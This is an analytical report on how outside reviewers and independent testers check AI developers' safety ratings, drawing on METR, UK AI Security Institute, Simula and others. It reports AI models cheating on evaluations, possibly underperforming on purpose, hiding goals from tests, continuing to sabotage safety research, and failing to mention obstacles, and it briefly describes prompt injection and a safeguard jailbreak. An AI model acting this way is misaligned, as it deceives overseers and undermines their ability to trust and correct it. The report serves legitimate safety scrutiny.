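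It is also unclear whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 to the same standard as GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the news report didn't identify them. Infobae reports that both GPT-6.2 models fail more often than GPT-6 Astra did to mention obstacles they encountered. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault it had recently rejected. OpenAI disclosed the problem and said it was investigating, but readers would need scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests to tell which explanation is right.

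### The claim that developers exaggerate danger

Some critics think the incentive works in the opposite direction, and that AI companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products' power or to obtain rules that would burden smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to influence regulation in its own favour.

There is some evidence that developers have a motive to exaggerate risk. Anthropic writes that it planned to use evidence from crossing its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that the principles behind such policies helped to inform early AI laws. Customers also learn from a "Critical" cybersecurity rating that a model is very good at finding software flaws. But a company that sincerely believed in the danger would also want regulation, so we can't tell from its requests for rules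 whether it is exaggerating.

A better test of commercial pressure is whether a developer's ratings hurt its own products. OpenAI restricted its models after rating them Critical, which made them somewhat less useful for permitted work. It could have cited some evidence for a milder rating of GPT-6.2, because no model in outside tests by the firm Irregular solved the 15 hardest challenges or successfully attacked a fully protected target. Outsiders have also found growing danger. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

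Anthropic's prospectus is harder to interpret. Nearly a third of its 335 pages describe risks, including catastrophic ones. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings quoted by CBS News, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, so the long list may not be a boast about the technology. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" for investors, and mentioned the risk to humanity's survival only briefly. If he is right, the company is less alarming when it wants people to buy its shares, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it uses fear to sell itself.

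A developer could overstate what its model can do before safeguards and also understate the risk that remains after them, because its most profitable message might be that the model is extremely powerful and the safeguards are excellent. Evidence that a company exaggerates its models' abilities therefore wouldn't show that a "low" rating for the remaining risk is too high.

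## What outside reviewers found in developers' arguments

An employee who has argued for a low risk rating that benefits their company may not notice the weakest step in the argument. Outside reviewers can look for that step without testing the model themselves. They list the claims the rating depends on, judge the evidence and reasoning for each, and search for counterexamples. They then say separately whether they agree with the rating.

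METR's reviews of Anthropic follow this method closely. For each claim, METR asks whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. It calls an objection minor if the objection is very unlikely to change the conclusion, significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and critical if it would make METR reject the conclusion. METR raised no critical objections in its two reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage.

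### METR on Anthropic's sabotage reports

Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative and that contributes to a later catastrophe. In its pilot report, Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

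METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, an internal review by its own stress-testing team, and sample data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that no training had quietly reduced a relevant ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but managed to interview only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

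Anthropic first reported that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what the model will do. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic may well have given its first answer in good faith, but the answer was too reassuring and might have stood if METR hadn't followed up.

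Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's main objection was that Anthropic also relied on this claim to argue that the model wasn't recognising tests or concealing a bad motive, which might take very little reasoning. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about its behavioural tests and its monitoring. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful actions for two of the nine routes to catastrophe. It had cited how easily people could manipulate Opus 4 as a sign of limited ability, but METR considered this almost irrelevant.

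METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough for these faults to matter much. Anthropic had also dealt with many earlier objections. METR's previous draft contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the final version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, is about the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the report on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version.

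| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained in this way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own | Significant objections, mostly agreed | Minor objections, agreed |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Minor objections, agreed | Minor objections, agreed |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant objections, uncertain | Significant objections, uncertain |
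| Limits on its abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant objections, agreed | Significant objections, agreed |

Between the two versions, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones. A developer can answer an objection by adding evidence or by rewording the sentence METR objected to, so readers can't tell from the count alone how much the argument improved. METR recommends that readers use its review of the February version, which covers the report as Anthropic first sent it.

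METR had two major objections left. The first was that Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals might not be sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests, and Anthropic hadn't examined in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The second was that Anthropic's assessment had missed minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. For instance, while measuring what the models could do, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though METR hadn't set up or checked the two sets of runs in the same way.

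A few missed cases can imply many more. Suppose a developer finds 20 kinds of misbehaviour and outsiders independently find 5, of which 3 are already on the developer's list. The developer caught 60% of what the outsiders found. If it caught the same share of all kinds, there are about 33 in total (20 ÷ 0.6). The two groups found 22 between them, so about 11 remain undiscovered. The true number could easily be higher, because both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous behaviour. The missing kinds may not be serious, and METR considered the ones it knew about to be of low severity.

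METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic also used for its rating of automated research. METR wanted predictions that could be proven wrong, such as which long tasks the model would fail.

METR could be uncertain about one of the four claims and still agree with the rating because sabotage requires several things to go wrong together:

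risk = P(dangerous goals) × P(tests miss them) × P(catastrophe despite the safeguards)

If the three probabilities are, for illustration, 5 percent, 20 percent and 1 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, the risk is 0.01 percent. If the tests always missed dangerous goals, the risk would be 0.05 percent, so failed tests can raise it at most fivefold. But if the last probability is really 10 percent, because the model is more capable than Anthropic thinks, the risk rises tenfold. With both errors, it is 0.5 percent, fifty times the first figure. Weak evidence about ability can therefore undermine such an argument more than weak tests for bad goals.

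METR was more confident because, after Anthropic wrote its report, the public used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic also privately gave METR information that never appeared in the report, which weakened or resolved several objections. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

In one private disclosure, Anthropic told METR that there were some faults in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious task without attracting attention. Anthropic said the model probably performed worse than reported, which would mean the published result overstated the danger. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed mistakes.

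METR also wanted Anthropic to restore a condition that was in the pilot report but not in the Opus 4.6 report. The pilot report's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards.

In both reviews, METR accepted that a low risk on every listed route to catastrophe meant a low risk overall. After the Hugging Face break-in, thezvi rejected the same inference in the August report. Careful readers can disagree about whether a step in an argument is sound, so one review isn't enough to settle the question.

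### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed it using methods from older safety-critical industries and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four months of one person's time in total. They had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

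Google DeepMind's argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to the company's tests. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through misalignment, so the reviewers concentrated on whether they were true.

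Google DeepMind had supported the first premise by reasoning that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, and that a model under similar oversight couldn't either. The reviewers found two counterexamples, both accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

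The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the statement about people, because one bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. It's a weaker objection to the claim about models, since an accident isn't the same as covertly pursuing a harmful aim. Knight Capital's loss doesn't count as severe under the reviewers' definition, which requires losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The reviewers supplied that definition because Google DeepMind hadn't given one.

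For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the ability being tested than if it had it. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model couldn't reliably do what these tests required, but only weak support for the more important claims that it would lack stealth and situational awareness when people actually used it.

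The same results can support one claim more than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the ability fails the tests 95 percent of the time, and a model with it fails 30 percent of the time because the tests are imperfect. If a model fails, someone who started at even odds should put the chance that it lacks the ability at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30), or 76 percent. In deployment, the model may have tools and stored memories that the tests didn't include. If a model that would have the ability under those conditions fails the tests 70 percent of the time, the chance that it lacks the ability in deployment is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or 58 percent. The reviewers didn't publish numbers like these because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the tests too closely related to one another.

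The reviewers also had trouble working out what the safety case covered. Google DeepMind hadn't said whether "the model" included its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a research team or across a company of about 185,000 employees that runs Android, Gmail and Google Search. They thought company-wide use would require much stronger evidence.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether the case had informed any decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. If it was only research, that standard was harsh. Some of their demands would also be hard for anyone to meet. For example, they criticised the lack of proof that the model hadn't underperformed on purpose, but no known method can reliably prove this. They praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most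 developers do, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of what a high-stakes deployment would require, though they didn't conclude that the model was dangerous. Their paper is dated April 2026, ten months after the company's June 2025 report on the model, which was too late to influence that release. They suggest that closer contact with a developer could save time, because reviewers could return an incomplete case at once and ask for what was missing.

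### A regression beneath a reassuring headline

Reviewers can also examine how a developer presents its results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses the documents, not the models themselves. Simula's main complaint is that Anthropic gave a reassuring headline and little prominence to several safety regressions. The most striking regression was that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research.

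When it released the models in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Simula's example uses a figure from the UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic printed in the card. The institute showed models a record in which they appeared to have already begun undermining AI safety research, and observed whether they continued. Mythos 5 actively continued 14 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

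Simula's "seven times" is therefore correct for Mythos Preview, and for Opus 4.8 the factor is fourteen. But Simula's summary omits that Mythos 5 compromised the research only when the institute supplied a record of earlier misbehaviour. The institute warned that the result may not carry over to real use, where a model might never meet such a situation. It still called the increase noteworthy, partly because a small misstep in real work could grow into a larger one. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't tell how precise the 14 percent is.

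Simula also reports that Mythos 5 was worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. The card's results on this are mixed.

| Test (lower is safer) | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued undermining research after an apparent start | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| External prompt injection test, 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
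| Prompt injection while browsing, with the safeguards in use at release | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Prompt injection while browsing, with updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

The card's executive summary mentions the external test, on which Mythos 5 did best, but neither the browsing results nor the 14 percent. The list of main findings, about a hundred pages in, mentions that Mythos 5 more readily continues misbehaviour but leaves out the figure, which is on page 130. Anthropic adds in that list that it doesn't find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". Simula's complaint is therefore fair for these two results. It is less convincing for another of Simula's examples, the model's responses to people discussing self-harm, because the executive summary says that these responses had become worse.

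The headline may also be true of the average, which Anthropic calculated from about 2,900 automated investigations per model. But a model can match its predecessor on average while being much worse in one unusual situation. Anthropic could have made this clearer by reporting the largest regression beside the average. It also planned to deploy updated browsing safeguards, so a regression in the model need not remain in the product.

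Simula also objects to a safeguard that reduced performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Anthropic corrected the card two days after release and now says the safeguard switches to an Opus model and notifies people who use Anthropic's apps. That seems to answer the objection, at least for those users.

Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so the pattern may be common among developers, though comparing a few cards can't establish how common. Simula also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others.

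### What the reports leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for reports of chemical and biological tests of AI models, which makes it easier to compare documents from different companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test represents, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human scores used for comparison, and how the results were interpreted. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

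Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually scored each test independently before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report. Individually, the reports met fewer. On their best-reported tests, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Claude 4's met 11 of 23, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's met 5 of 19, again counting partial success.

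No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have overturned the conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a risk rating, because tests do little to support a rating if no result would have changed the developer's mind.

OpenAI's results for o3 show how an omission can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 percent on a virology test, the same as its predecessor o1, but it had used an easier version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's designers ran the harder version they recommend, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI's result hid this improvement, perhaps because the easier version was saturated. The designers published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

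Reed and colleagues also added the human expert scores that Google DeepMind had left out of its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favor, though, because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

The checklist measures how fully a developer reports its tests, so a developer could meet every criterion for a test that measures the wrong thing. The three reports were written before the checklist existed, so their results are best used as a baseline for later reports. Developers could meet many of the unmet criteria with little effort, for instance by publishing one example question with any dangerous details removed.

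### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic used Claude to review the Mythos 5 card in June, before Claude criticised the draft August risk report. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview access to many of its internal discussion channels and asked whether the card's draft alignment chapter misrepresented or left out anything important.

Claude concluded that the chapter represented Anthropic's internal view honestly. It noted that Anthropic had been vague in a few places for competitive reasons, and that staff had expected some of the regressions because of decisions the chapter didn't describe. Anthropic published the review but not Claude's list of possible concerns, and thought the review slightly more positive than that list seemed to justify.

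Claude also praised the draft for presenting the UK institute's findings in full, while Simula thought Anthropic had underplayed them. Both could be right, because a developer can print a result in full but put it where few people will read it.

Claude could read most of the internal discussion and compare it with the draft, whereas METR had interviewed only one employee for its first review. But Anthropic trained Claude, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish. Claude also mistook itself for the model under assessment. When it could read its earlier reviews, it produced nearly the same review again, so Anthropic had to tell it not to read them. Claude's review is a useful internal check for omissions, but it can't replace outside review.

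### Which documents reviewers get to see

Reviewers can find faults only in arguments that developers let them read. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available and left out companies that had published either no report for their main model or too little to compare. Barrett and colleagues could examine Google DeepMind's argument only because the company had published it. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports with the company's cooperation, and in 2026 Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review.

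A simple count of known faults would therefore favour the developers that publish least. Their arguments may be worse than those reviewed here, or they may be careful but private. Barrett and colleagues worry that criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all. Readers can reduce that risk by treating a missing safety case as worse than a flawed one.

METR has agreed with the conclusion in all three of its reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, but this may partly reflect selection, because a developer that expects a reviewer to reject its rating has less reason to invite a review. Three agreements between the same two organisations are weak evidence of how often developers in general are right.

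We also can't infer an optimistic bias from the fact that most of the reviewers' objections concern overconfidence. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, so they were more likely to find hidden dangers than excessive caution. To measure bias, reviewers would have to search equally hard for places where the developer overstated the danger, as it apparently did in the faulty experiment on Opus 4.6.

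| Review | Verdict on the evidence | Verdict on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| METR, pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Mostly adequate, with three significant objections | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| METR, Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Clearly presented, but several claims were weak without more analysis | Agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of weeks of public use |
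| METR, Opus 4.6 automated research, May 2026 | Inadequate in the published report | Agreed that the risk was very low, on the strength of other evidence |
| Barrett and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, April 2026 | Moderate support for narrow claims, weak support for claims about deployment | Gave no estimate of the risk, but found the case inadequate for a high-stakes deployment |
| Simula, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Regressions disclosed but underplayed, and some of the strongest results impossible for outsiders to reproduce | Did not assess the models' risk |
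| Reed and colleagues, three reports from spring 2025 | No report met 7 of the 23 criteria | Did not assess the models' risk |
| Claude, alignment chapter of the Mythos 5 card, June 2026 | A fair account of what Anthropic knew | Gave no separate rating of the risk |

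## Repeating a developer's tests independently

Reviewers of a developer's argument usually have to accept the test scores in it, but outsiders can check those scores by running the tests themselves. If developers' scores for dangerous abilities were consistently lower than outsiders' scores, that would be fairly direct evidence of an optimistic bias, provided both had run the tests the same way.

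### The comparison that would isolate bias

The developer and the outsider would test the same version of the model on the same tasks, with the same tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. Let *dᵢ* be the developer's score on test *i* and *oᵢ* the outsider's, with a higher score meaning a more dangerous model. Over *n* tests:

average gap = (1/*n*) × Σ (*oᵢ* − *dᵢ*)

If the average is clearly above zero, the developer's scores understate the danger.

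One test is rarely enough to tell a real gap between two scores from chance. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Its score will typically vary by about 5 points from run to run, and the gap between two runs by about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a 7-point gap on a single test. Over 25 such tests, the average gap would typically vary by only about 1.4 points, so chance alone would rarely produce an average gap of 4 points.

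The developer would also have to hand over its scores before seeing the outsider's, or it could quietly change the embarrassing ones. Both sides would need to agree on the tests in advance and publish every pair of scores.

This comparison detects mistakes and bias in how the developer runs, scores and reports its tests, but not a weak set-up, because the outsider has copied it. The outsider should therefore rerun the tests with the best tools it can find. If the developer reports 40 percent, and the outsider gets 42 percent with the developer's tools and 60 percent with its own, about 18 points come from the tools. The developer might not have had the better tools. The 18 points would be stronger evidence of bias if the developer had used better tools on tests where it wanted a high score.

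Outsiders often can't repeat a developer's tests because they don't know the original conditions. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers, and scored from 0 to 2 how fully each described several aspects of the testing. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they did it, but only 0.35 for their access to the model and their resources, such as time and computing power. Thirteen reports gave no information about access or resources. The newest report dates from February 2025, so current ones may be better.

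The model version can also change during testing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The institute's result therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards than the one OpenAI describes.

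### Large gaps without any bias

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and is scored on how efficiently it does this compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other set-up uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare scores within the same row of this table.

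| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's features | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize ran both set-ups, so the gap can't come from a developer and an outsider testing differently. But if OpenAI had published the lower score and ARC Prize the higher one, readers might well have accused OpenAI of hiding what its model could do.

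Both scores are useful. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. For a danger test, the higher score is more relevant, because a capable attacker would use whatever features worked best. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that set-up.

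The scoring rule can matter even more than the set-up. METR measures a model's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* notes that length means the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. METR estimates the horizon by giving the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

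GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated three time horizons from the same runs, one for each way of treating the cheating attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
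| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

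A developer and an outsider could therefore analyse identical records and report figures that differ more than twentyfold without either being biased. They would have to agree before the test on how to treat cheating. They would also need to give the model the same instructions, because METR thinks a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

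In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day in August. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models so the other could complete its tests. The tests mostly concerned what the models tended to do in difficult simulated situations, and neither company was checking the other's risk ratings.

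*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic mainly used a Claude model to invent scenarios and play the user in long conversations. The main scores drew on about 1,250 of these conversations for each model tested. Another Claude model scored the behaviour, almost always blind to which model it was judging. Anthropic ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

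Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 was somewhat too ready to flatter users or agree with them. But in a separate set of conversations, where the testing agent chose its own approach, o3 resisted misuse no better than the Claude models.

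OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly better than o3 on one of these tests. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, they refused up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers.

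Each company reported areas where the other's models did better, which is some evidence against crude favouritism. But the models were already public, so an unflattering result couldn't delay a launch.

Anthropic had also built its testing software for Claude, and OpenAI's models often made mistakes with the unfamiliar format for using tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 percent of conversations. Bowman and colleagues also couldn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which also lowered OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Claude models were much more successful at secretly completing a harmful side task, but the researchers attributed most of the difference to their software.

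OpenAI's tests may have made Claude look better than it was. For one test, people had searched for conversations that made OpenAI's own models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude may have had different weaknesses that nobody had searched for.

The exercise falls short of the paired design because neither company repeated the other's tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on both companies' models, so no score from one company has a matching score from the other. They could have produced matching scores with little extra work by exchanging a few tests and running them on the same models.

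It's unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic will test each other's models again. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the first tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations over a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models without keeping the data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped a deal after it reached the contract stage. Even if they revive it, tests of models already on sale would come too late to correct a model's risk rating before release.

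### Outside tests of models that developers had rated

Even without paired tests, we can compare what developers concluded about a model with what outsiders found. METR and the UK AI Security Institute provide most of the cases from 2026. The table adds one from the security firm Irregular because its results were milder than the developer's rating.

| Model and outside tester | Developer's position | Outside finding | Comparison |
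|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR | Risk from automated research "very low" | Agreed, partly because of its own tests | Agreement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Below the High threshold for self-improvement | Below the Critical threshold, which is higher | Agreement on the weaker claim only |
| GPT-5.5, UK institute | Safeguards should block malicious cybersecurity requests | One jailbreak got past them, before later updates | More danger |
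| Mythos 5, UK institute | Misaligned behaviour low and similar to an earlier model's | More willing to continue sabotage in one test | More danger in one situation |
| GPT-6 Astra, UK institute | Critical in cybersecurity | More unauthorised attacks in simulations than two earlier models | Both found serious danger |
| GPT-6.2, Irregular | Critical in cybersecurity | Failed the 15 hardest challenges and didn't break into a fully protected target | Less danger than the label might suggest |
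| Internal Anthropic model close to Mythos 5.2, METR | Mythos 5.2 below the threshold for automated research | Research about 1.9 times as fast, possibly three times | Unsettled |

OpenAI must have rated Sol below High for self-improvement, because in November it called GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to meet that threshold, in a passage that thezvi quotes. METR ruled out only Critical, and because its own measurement had failed, it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. If those scores were too low, METR could have underestimated Sol too. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if METR had obtained a robust figure itself.

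The outside testers found more danger than the developers did somewhat more often than they found less. But seven cases are too few to establish a bias, and I would hesitate to give them equal weight.

Disagreements between developers and outside testers range from a single simulated situation to a judgement about a whole field of research. Testers and journalists are more likely to publicise alarming results than reassuring ones. But outsiders often test a model before its release, and the developer can change its rating or safeguards in response. The published documents may then show agreement where the two sides originally disagreed.

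Small numbers of attempts also make it hard to compare a developer's results with an independent tester's. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, so OpenAI could have run the same simulation ten times and got one success or five without contradicting the institute's result.

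Outside testers can also underestimate a risk if they stop too early. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It later found that attackers could use them by adding another kind of attack.

Outsiders can also run the same tests on models from many developers. On the UK institute's expert-level cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, among the models it names, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If two models did equally well on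 dangerous tasks but their developers rated the same danger very differently, at least one developer would need to explain its rating, though such results don't measure bias directly.

### Comparing sales claims with danger tests

Even without access to the model, readers can compare the reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts behind a developer's advertised scores with those behind its danger tests. A developer gains from high scores when it advertises a model, but usually from low scores when it tests for danger. If it consistently used stronger settings for the advertised scores, the danger scores probably understate what customers could get the model to do.

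OpenAI's launches show two settings to look for, the number of agents and the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one launch test as a single model and 91.9 in "ultra mode", which divides the work among several agents, according to R&D World. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.2 percent on a test of analysing compiled software was for success "within four attempts". Extra attempts can raise a score considerably, so if a card advertised a four-attempt score but assessed danger with a single-attempt one, the model would look much more capable in the advertised results than in the danger assessment.

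A developer's reaction to a low score can be equally informative. When Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's staff were "puzzled" and examined the model's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action and removed older parts of long conversations. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

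OpenAI was right to investigate, and it recommends that others use the same two settings when they compare models. It should therefore use them in its own danger tests too, wherever they help. A developer should be just as puzzled by a surprisingly low score on a danger test, but because that score is good news for the company, it may not look for a fault.

OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two most capable models it had released for cybersecurity, yet thezvi reports that the model's results fell slightly on the biology tests for the High threshold. He worries that the model recognised the tests and underperformed. The fall could also be due to chance, or a side effect of training the model to refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI could help identify the cause by repeating the biology tests with the strongest settings and reading the failed attempts, as it did for the puzzle games.

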